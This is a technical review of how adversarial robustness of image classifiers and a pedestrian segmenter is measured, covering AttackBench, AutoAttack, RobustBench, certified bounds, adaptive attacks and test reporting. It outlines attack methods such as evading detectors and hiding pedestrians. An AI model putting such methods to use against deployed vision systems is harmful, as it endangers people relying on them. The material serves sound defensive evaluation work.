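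Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unchanged images, and each area lies under a curve of robust accuracy plotted against the budget. The "best" attack is a hypothetical one that uses the smallest perturbation any implementation found for each image, and ε₀ is the budget at which it brings accuracy to zero. Suppose that ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 2, so ρ · ε₀ is 1.8. If the best attack's area is 0.6 and another attack's is 0.9, the other attack scores (1.8 − 0.9)/(1.8 − 0.6), or 75%. An attack that finds no successful perturbation within ε₀ scores 0%. The final score is the average over all models with the same dataset.

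A single very robust image can inflate these scores, because it alone may determine ε₀. If a model classifies every unchanged image correctly, each area is the average size of the smallest perturbations. If that average is 0.5 for the best attack and 0.6 for another, the other attack scores 80% when ε₀ is 1, but 98% when one very robust image raises ε₀ to 5. Small differences between high scores therefore mean little, and scores for different norms aren't comparable.

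| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% |

PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the weight of its size penalty during the search. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. On ImageNet, σ-zero led again in L0 with 99.8%, DDN in L2, and targeted APGD in L∞ with 99.2%. APGD led in L1 with 98.0% but took three times as long as PDPGD, which reached 97.3%. Only the L0 result on CIFAR-10 shows a clear gap between first and second place.

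The averages hide some very low scores on individual models. One implementation of FAB scored between 86% and 97% in L2 on four of the CIFAR-10 models but 1.2% on the fifth, a defence that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. FAB found adversarial examples for 98% of that model's images, but only at large distances from the originals. FAB relies on a linear estimate of the decision boundary, which is unreliable here because the defence makes the gradient change abruptly from point to point. DeepFool, which uses the same kind of estimate, also scored about 1% on this model, while DDN, which doesn't use one, scored 83%.

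### The same attack in different libraries

AttackBench comes closest to swapping a single part when it compares two implementations of the same attack. Some of the differences it finds between implementations are larger than those between rival attacks.

| Attack | Higher score | Lower score | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD in L1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9%, original code | 25.6%, ART library | One random start or five |
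| APGD in L2, ImageNet | 95.9%, AdvLib library | 36.2%, original code | DLR or cross-entropy as default loss |
| APGD in L∞, ImageNet | 97.0%, AdvLib library | 39.1%, original code | DLR or cross-entropy as default loss |

The drawback of extra starts, described earlier, may not fully explain the L1 result. ART's version of APGD averaged about 71% in L2 and 77.5% in L∞, so its L1 version probably has another weakness.

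The default loss is an even less certain explanation for the ImageNet results. On CIFAR-10, the original code with cross-entropy scored 97.5% in L∞, and AdvLib's version with DLR averaged about 96%. A loss that makes little difference on one dataset could still lower the score by 58 points on another, since Sheatsley and colleagues' rankings changed so much between datasets. But the two programs may differ in other ways, and Cinà and colleagues don't report running one program with both losses, which would show whether the loss caused the gap.

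The lower end of the ranking also needs caution. When images came in batches, the TorchAttacks version of APGD stopped after one forward pass and never computed a gradient, so it was counted as successful only on images the model already got wrong. By the formula it should score zero, but the published tables give it between 56% and 71% on the five CIFAR-10 models in L2. Given one image at a time, the same program did about as well as the original. The leading attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so an error in how failures are handled would affect them much less.

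### Why the studies disagree about Adam

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, and none of those ranked first uses a fixed step size. Few of the leading attacks use Adam or momentum, which is hard to reconcile with a study in which Adam performed best in almost every comparison.

Computing time and differences between the models could both contribute to the disagreement, but neither can be the main explanation. Cinà and colleagues attacked large image classifiers, whereas four of the seven datasets in the other study contain no images, and its MNIST model has only two convolutional layers. Most of the threat models in that study also count computing time, and Adam often finds adversarial examples quickly. However, the same disagreement appears within that study's MNIST results, where time played no role. The table covers its 192 L2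 attacks, 48 for each optimiser.

| Optimiser | Attacks that reduced accuracy below 1% | Smallest budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 48 of 48 | 0.16 |
| Plain steps | 30 of 48 | 0.16 |
| APGD's rule | 10 of 48 | 0.12 |
| FAB's rule | 0 of 48 | None |

APGD's rule produced the eight best attacks, although it failed in most combinations. Adam worked in every combination, but its best attack ranked eleventh. The change of variables explains why APGD's rule failed more often. With that change and no saliency map or random start, Adam worked under all four losses, at budgets of 0.21 to 0.27, while APGD's rule failed under all of them.

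The studies measure different things. Sheatsley and colleagues tested Adam in arbitrary combinations of parts, many of them badly matched. AttackBench ranks attacks whose inventors had already chosen parts that work together, so Adam's tolerance of badly matched parts gives it no advantage there. Someone assembling an untested attack has good reason to start with Adam, but with time to match the parts, they can probably do better using steps that shrink as progress slows, at least in L2 and L∞. In L0, eight of the ten best attacks on MNIST used Adam.

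The evidence that shrinking the step size during a run makes an attack stronger is reasonable but not overwhelming. BIM, which keeps its step size fixed, scored 94.6% in L∞ on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.5% for APGD, which shrinks it. The two were less than three points apart on four of the five models, but APGD led by almost ten on the fifth, a defence that keeps only the strongest activations. APGD also uses momentum, so the shrinking steps may not account for the whole lead even there.

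The effect of normalising the gradient is harder to judge. All 576 attacks in the older study normalise it, so there are none without normalisation to compare them with. In AttackBench the leaders normalise it, but so does FGSM, which came near the bottom because it takes only one step. Knowing which features the leading attacks share isn't enough to tell how much each feature contributed. To measure the effect of normalisation, someone would have to remove it from a leading attack such as DDN or σ-zero, retune the step size and repeat the benchmark.

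### Best among the attacks tried

Both studies compare attacks with the best result in their own collection, but they calculate that result differently. The Pareto Ensemble Attack uses the single best attack for the whole set of images at each budget, while AttackBench uses the best attack for each image. If one attack fools half the images and another fools the other half, the model's accuracy is 50% under the first method and zero under the second. AttackBench's standard is therefore stricter.

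Neither standard is a proven minimum, and a better attack could lower every existing score. In the earlier example with ε₀ = 1, an attack with an average perturbation of 0.6 scored 80% against a best average of 0.5. If a new attack brought the best average down to 0.3 and ε₀ stayed the same, the old attack's score would drop to 57%. A high score is also less reassuring if all the attacks in the collection share a weakness, and the collection is less varied than 102 different attacks would be, because its 102 implementations cover only 20 attacks.

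Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench so that such corrections would take little computation. It stores the smallest perturbation found for each image, so adding an attack requires running only that attack and recalculating the scores. They planned to keep the ranking up to date this way, but their project page still lists the original 20 attacks and 102 implementations.

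## Testing vision systems with structured sets of attacks

Attacks can only set an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, and a lower limit requires a proof, because a better search might find adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

### Attacks and proofs

For one handwritten-digit classifier, researchers have both a lower and an upper limit on robust accuracy. A proof shows that at least 93.32% of the test digits keep their correct label if no pixel changes by more than 0.3. In tests by Croce and Hein, the attack suite AutoAttack lowered the classifier's robust accuracy to 93.96%. The true figure lies between these limits, which leaves about 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided. The classifier's developers had reported 96.38%, more than two points too high.

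Limits this close are rare, because a simple proof has to assume the worst at every layer of a network. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, give a condition of this kind. If the network's nonlinear functions never increase distances (ReLU is one that doesn't), the label can't change as long as

margin > √2 · c · ε · B₁ · B₂ · … · B_L.

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. B₁ to B_L are upper bounds on how much each of the L layers can lengthen a vector. The factor c converts the budget ε to L2, so it is 1 for an L2 budget and the square root of the number of colour values in the image for an L∞ budget.

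For a CIFAR-10 network with five layers that can each double a vector's length, the margin has to exceed 23 at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 79 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. With ten such layers, the L∞ threshold rises to about 2,500. Most real perturbations would be stretched far less than the condition allows for, so an image can be safe and still fail it. Yan and colleagues don't present the condition as a tight certificate.

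Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label, without examining the network's internals. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, no perturbation with an L2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this limit is 0.58. That is small for a large photograph, where a change of 8/255 in every colour value has a length of 12.2. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because p is estimated from samples.

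Smoothing works on ImageNet classifiers. In 2019, Assion and colleagues considered segmentation and detection out of reach for provable methods, but researchers have since extended smoothing to both. However, it certifies the smoothed model, which is slower and usually less accurate than the original. Any such proof also covers only the images it was run on. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that this is much weaker than a proof in cryptography, because what matters is whether the model is robust on the next image it receives. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack on certified defences, the "Shadow Attack", which doesn't refute the proofs because it makes larger changes than they cover.

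For most vision systems, then, testers still depend on attacks, and the practical problem is choosing a set that is unlikely to miss much.

### AutoAttack, a small and deliberately varied set

The four attacks in AutoAttack fail for different reasons. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the targeted DLR loss. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation instead of the highest loss, and Square Attack uses no gradients. AutoAttack fixes all settings in advance. The white-box attacks take 100 steps per run, targeted APGD and FAB each try nine wrong classes, and Square Attack is limited to 5,000 queries.

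The table shows the robust accuracy, in per cent, of five defended models under each attack, alongside the figures the defences' developers had reported. The first four models classify CIFAR-10 images, and the last is the digit classifier with the proof.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
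| A different training loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Keeping only the strongest activations | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| A variant of adversarial training | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Training for provable robustness | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 | 96.38 |

On the first model, the other three attacks together lower the DLR result by only 0.24 points. On the second, a tester using only the cross-entropy attack would have reported 89% robust accuracy for a model that has none. On the third, FAB found no adversarial images, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean images. On the fourth, DLR and FAB leave similar accuracy but succeed on partly different images, so combining the attacks lowers accuracy by another two points.

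Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 defended models without random components. For all but one, the suite gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The DLR attack was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, whereas the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

To test randomised defences, Croce and Hein modified their suite of attacks. They averaged each gradient over 20 draws and left out FAB, because its perturbations barely cross the decision boundary and a little randomness undoes them. In all nine tests, they measured less robustness with the modified suite than the defences' developers had found, by more than 10 points in seven.

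They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it has become one. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls its use an "unwritten rule".

### RobustBench and its leading models

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks. A fixed suite can only rank models fairly if it works about equally well on all of them, so *RobustBench* (2020) excludes models with zero gradients, randomised models, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input. These features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The maintainers also worry that developers will tune defences to AutoAttack, so they invite attacks designed for particular models and list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

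Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leaders as of July 2026, along with the best accuracy of any ordinary model on the same images.

| Images and budget | Leader, clean images | Leader, under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
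| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four leading models use MeanSparse, which adjusts a network's internal activations after adversarial training. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what researchers can now achieve.

The choice of attack affects measured robustness even among leading models. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21% accuracy for what appears to be the CIFAR-10 leader under 50 steps of PGD, three points higher than under AutoAttack. That difference is as large as the gap between many neighbouring models on such a leaderboard.

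The CIFAR-10 score should probably be judged against a ceiling of about 90%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of data and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They also ran a small study in which people looked at the attacked images that had fooled the best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of these images no longer showed what their labels said, so a model could be marked wrong for classifying them correctly.

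The excluded models are harder to test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) proposes a classifier that compares each image with typical features of each class, which it partly estimates from the other images in the same batch. A small change to one image can abruptly alter those estimates, so the gradient is unreliable. The researchers therefore attacked two smoother stand-ins for the model, tried the resulting images on the real one, and also ran Square Attack. Under this procedure, their method raised one CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%.

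That is above RobustBench's leading score, but the two scores aren't comparable. A two-point gain is smaller than the errors that weak attacks have caused elsewhere. Gradient attacks on substitute models are also weaker than attacks on the model itself. The result is promising at best until someone attacks the model in another way.

### Robustness to one kind of change under another

A leaderboard score measures robustness under only one norm and one budget. Yan and colleagues measured how well robustness to one norm transfers to others. They trained the same networks against different norms and tested each under three: L∞ of 8/255, L2 of 0.5 and L1 of 12. An image counts towards the "union" column only if the model classifies it correctly under all three. These are their results for PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

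| Trained against | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| L2 | 87.58% | 25.91% | 65.53% | 25.00% | 20.52% |
| L1 | 84.08% | 17.10% | 59.15% | 53.05% | 17.10% |
| L∞ and L1 | 79.21% | 40.84% | 64.86% | 52.15% | 40.37% |

Training against L∞ gives fair protection in L2 and almost none in L1. This makes sense because an L1 budget of 12 lets the attacker switch twelve colour values from minimum to maximum, while L∞ training only exposes the model to small changes spread across the image. Averaging the first row's three attack results would give 37%, which obscures the weak L1 result. Training against both L∞ and L1 lowers the L∞ result by five points and raises the L1 result by 44.

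ViT-B, a vision transformer trained against L∞ alone, did not follow this pattern. It kept 32.59% accuracy under L1 attacks and 30.97% under L∞ attacks. Yan and colleagues' default attack was APGD with only ten steps. They also used it in training, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against because a model can adapt to one particular attack. All these figures may therefore be too high, and a stronger L1 attack could remove part of the transformer's advantage.

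Another of their results is a better argument for testing several norms. They trained a large convolutional network against L∞ and L1 with Muon, a recent rule for updating a network's weights. Between the best version saved during training and the last, the network's L1 accuracy fell from 47.68% to 11.10%. Its L∞ accuracy fell much less, from 39.99% to 37.87%, so someone checking only L∞ would have seen nothing alarming.

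*Auto-ART* (2026) automates this kind of check. It first looks for signs of gradient masking, then runs attacks in all three norms. The paper reports that this exposed failures in RobustBench models that testing in a single norm had missed. Its tests use different attacks for each norm (including APGD for L∞, but the older DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks for L2), so differences in results between norms may partly reflect the attacks.

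Other benchmarks include image changes that are not bounded by a norm. RobustBench has a separate ranking for common corruptions, such as blur and fog, which are not optimised against the model. ImageNet-UA uses attacks that are optimised against the model, such as artificial snow and elastic distortion, but were not used in its training. SemSegBench and DetecBench, from 2025, test segmentation networks and object detectors under both adversarial attacks and common corruptions.

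### A test plan for a pedestrian segmenter

Suppose a company wants to test a network that labels street scenes for a car, and cares most about pedestrians. Assion's taxonomy has four kinds of specificity, three scopes, four kinds of imperceptibility and five levels of model knowledge, which makes 240 combinations. Each combination would also need a loss, a search method and several budgets, so testing them all is too much work for most teams.

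Software testers often face this problem and settle for a set of tests in which every pair of options from different categories appears at least once. Here that takes at least 20 tests, because there are five levels of knowledge and four kinds of specificity, and each test can cover only one pairing of the two. The plan below uses exactly 20. Each cell gives the kind of imperceptibility and the scope.

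| Knowledge | Untargeted | Static target | Dynamic target | Confusing target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Norm, individual | Attention, contextual | Output, universal | Detector, individual |
| Visible scores | Attention, universal | Norm, universal | Detector, contextual | Output, individual |
| Limited queries | Detector, contextual | Output, individual | Norm, individual | Attention, universal |
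| Labels only | Norm, universal | Detector, individual | Attention, individual | Output, contextual |
| No access to outputs | Detector, universal | Attention, individual | Output, contextual | Norm, contextual |

Assion uses "attention" for changes, such as a slight rotation, that people overlook for reasons other than a small norm. "Output" means that the resulting labels look plausible, and "detector" means that monitoring software raises no alarm.

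In the dynamic-target test in the top row, for instance, the attacker looks for one perturbation that removes pedestrians from nearly every scene while the output remains a believable street. In the test below it, the attacker has only the scores and must find a perturbation that works in one kind of situation, such as rain, and gets past a detector.

The plan leaves out untargeted attacks that must produce a plausible output, because an untargeted attacker tries to get as many pixels as possible misclassified, as any class, and the result will rarely look plausible. This removes 15 of the 240 combinations. Others are possible but hardly worth running, such as a universal perturbation found from labels alone, which could take an enormous number of queries.

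Many combinations are also dominated, meaning that another test is at least as hard on the model. An attacker with full knowledge can do anything a less informed one can, and a perturbation that works on every image also works on each one. In principle, a tester looking for the worst case could therefore run only white-box attacks on individual images. But black-box attacks are still useful for detecting gradient masking, and universal attacks for simulating an attacker who can't compute a new perturbation for every frame.

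The plan's main weakness is that it covers every pair of options but not every larger combination. The attack by Metzen and colleagues that hid pedestrians was white-box, universal and limited by a norm, with a dynamic target. The table includes every pair of those options, but never all four together. Pair coverage works well in ordinary software because two settings are often enough to trigger a fault. There is no comparable reason to expect the worst adversarial perturbation to depend on only two options, and the experiments by Sheatsley and colleagues showed how much the best choice of one part depends on the others.

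The table is an illustration and a starting point. A sensible tester would add the Metzen attack by hand, run the white-box tests in the top row with more steps and several losses, and put less effort into the cells that matter least. The score should be the share of pedestrians the network still finds, because overall pixel accuracy would hardly change if the network missed every pedestrian. If an attacker can reach the network only through the car's camera, the most worrying perturbations need physical trials after these tests.

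### More attacks, or better ones

A longer list of attacks doesn't necessarily make a stronger test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of BIM and PGD, which are nearly identical apart from the random start, so a tester gains more by running one of them and a very different attack than by running both. In the AutoAttack results, three extra attacks added almost nothing on an ordinary adversarially trained model, but on other models a single extra attack completely changed the result.

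If two attacks change images in similar ways, fool the classifier about equally often and are equally easy to detect, testing with one of them could be enough. It would help to know beforehand which attacks are redundant in this way, and Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, tried to find out from the perturbations. They ran 12 attacks in many configurations against two classifiers, using 100 CIFAR-10 images, and described each perturbation with 12 measures, including the usual norms and several image-quality scores. They then looked for clusters and tested whether the measures could predict an attack's success or its detection by two published detectors.

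The measures grouped only a few attacks with very similar formulas. They missed others that were just as closely related, and many attacks fitted no group. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that shrinking the set of attacks compromises the test.

That goes further than their evidence. They showed that the look of a perturbation is a poor guide to redundancy, but not that every attack is needed. A more direct approach is to record which images each attack succeeds on and drop the attacks that add none. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) similarly selects attacks by their results, from candidates that include AutoAttack's components. However, an attack dropped because it adds nothing on current models may be the only one that works on a future model.

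### Defences that need their own attack

The more serious objection to any fixed set of attacks is that defences are built after it. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences had been tested with adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one. The developers of nearly all thirteen had already run adaptive tests, but they had often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence.

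Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the original test might have failed, wrote a better loss function, and repeated this until the attack worked. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. A complicated defence often depended on one or two components, and attacking those was enough to defeat it.

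Much of the work went into finding a consistent loss, one for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. Average cross-entropy over the pixels of a street scene is inconsistent because it can keep rising on pixels that the model already misclassifies. If the loss is inconsistent, even a search that finds its maximum may return a useless perturbation.

To evade a detector, the attacker takes an ordinary photograph from a different class and searches for a perturbation that gives the attacked image nearly the same activations as that photograph at some layer of the network. To the detector, the attacked image then resembles a normal one, and the classifier gives it the wrong label.

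No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The maintainers of RobustBench partly disagree, arguing that a standard suite is accurate enough for most models once the three awkward kinds are excluded, and that adaptive tests take too long and can't be standardised.

In later tests, the automated tool A³ hardly improved on AutoAttack for models that relied on refined adversarial training, but it revealed large overestimates of robustness for some other defences. A fixed suite is therefore a reasonable test of plain adversarial training, but only a first step for a defence that adds a detector, a cleaning step or an unusual activation function. The word "cannot" now looks too strong, since A³ automated part of the expert's work and language-model agents have broken some published defences by themselves.

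### Whether real attackers work this way

Another objection, from Apruzzese and colleagues in industry and academia, is that "real attackers don't compute gradients." *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not identify a single attacker who had used gradients to make real adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network break-ins, where outsiders can see neither the model nor its outputs, and changing the traffic blindly is far easier than using gradients.

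*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed publicly documented cases, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS collection. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that researchers usually attack a model on its own, whereas a real attacker has to defeat the whole system around it. For example, the simulated car never ran a stop sign under five published attacks.

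One reply is that an attacker can get similar results without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could follow the structure of a gradient attack but try random changes and keep the best. This is slower, but Square Attack shows how well random search can work when the attacker can see the model's scores. Computing gradients has also become easier for people with little expertise, because coding agents can write the attack. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence about the next few years than about the past. The record of past attacks is also incomplete, because successful attackers have no reason to publish.

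*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a reason to test systems with attacks even when no attacker is expected. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while a deliberate search for failures may find it quickly. If a capable attacker can't make the system fail, random conditions probably won't either.

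This argument holds in only one direction. A model that withstands every change within a perturbation budget will also withstand random changes within it. But a successful attack doesn't show that the same failure would ever happen by chance, and most perturbations found by gradient search are so specific that they almost certainly wouldn't occur randomly. A faint pattern that hides pedestrians is evidence of a weakness in a car's vision network, but how much danger it adds on the road depends on whether anybody could and would use it.

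### What a test report should state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes a checklist for testing defences, and most of it applies to any model. The table shows the main items filled in for the pedestrian segmenter, with invented but realistic details.

| Entry | For the pedestrian segmenter |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker knows the network, can alter its digital input and wants pedestrians to disappear |
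| Size of the change | L∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, then larger ones until the attack always succeeds |
| Performance without an attack | Share of pedestrians found in unchanged scenes |
| Attacks | Loss, step rule, number of steps, restarts, queries and software version |
| Checks on the search | Results with twice as many steps, with a gradient-free attack and with random noise |
| Main result | Share of pedestrians found under the most damaging attack on each image |
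| Material for others | Code, network weights and a command that runs the whole system on one image |

The row on attacks needs more detail than most papers give. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robustness figures are particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation, and AttackBench found versions of the same attack that differed by dozens of points.

Doubling the number of attack steps should not raise the success rate, and neither a gradient-free attack nor trying 10,000 or more noise patterns per image should do better than the gradient attacks. If any of these checks fails, the attack needs to be fixed before its result can be trusted.

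The main result should combine the attacks image by image. If r(a, x) is 1 when the model withstands attack a on image x and 0 when it doesn't, the right figure is

mean over x of [minimum over a of r(a, x)].

Many papers instead average each attack's results over the images first and then report the strongest attack, which gives an equal or higher accuracy. For the model in the fourth row of the AutoAttack table, this raises the reported accuracy from 26.93% to 29.10%.

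Bunzel argues for also listing the accuracy of an ordinary model on unchanged images. Across 186 defended models from RobustBench, the average shortfall against the best ordinary model ranged from 7.7 points for CIFAR-10 in L2 to 29.5 points for CIFAR-100. The average shortfall against an ordinary model of the same or a similar design was 3.5 to 17.5 points. The second comparison is more useful to a buyer, though about half of its pairings use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact design.

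Regulation doesn't yet settle these choices. The European Union's AI Act calls for measures against adversarial examples in high-risk systems, where appropriate, but doesn't specify an attack, budget or pass mark. The checklist's developers warn against following it mechanically, because some of the best defences don't satisfy every item and a useless one could. A report on the segmenter should therefore also list the combinations that the company skipped and explain why, so that readers can tell which attacks the network withstood and which the company never tried.
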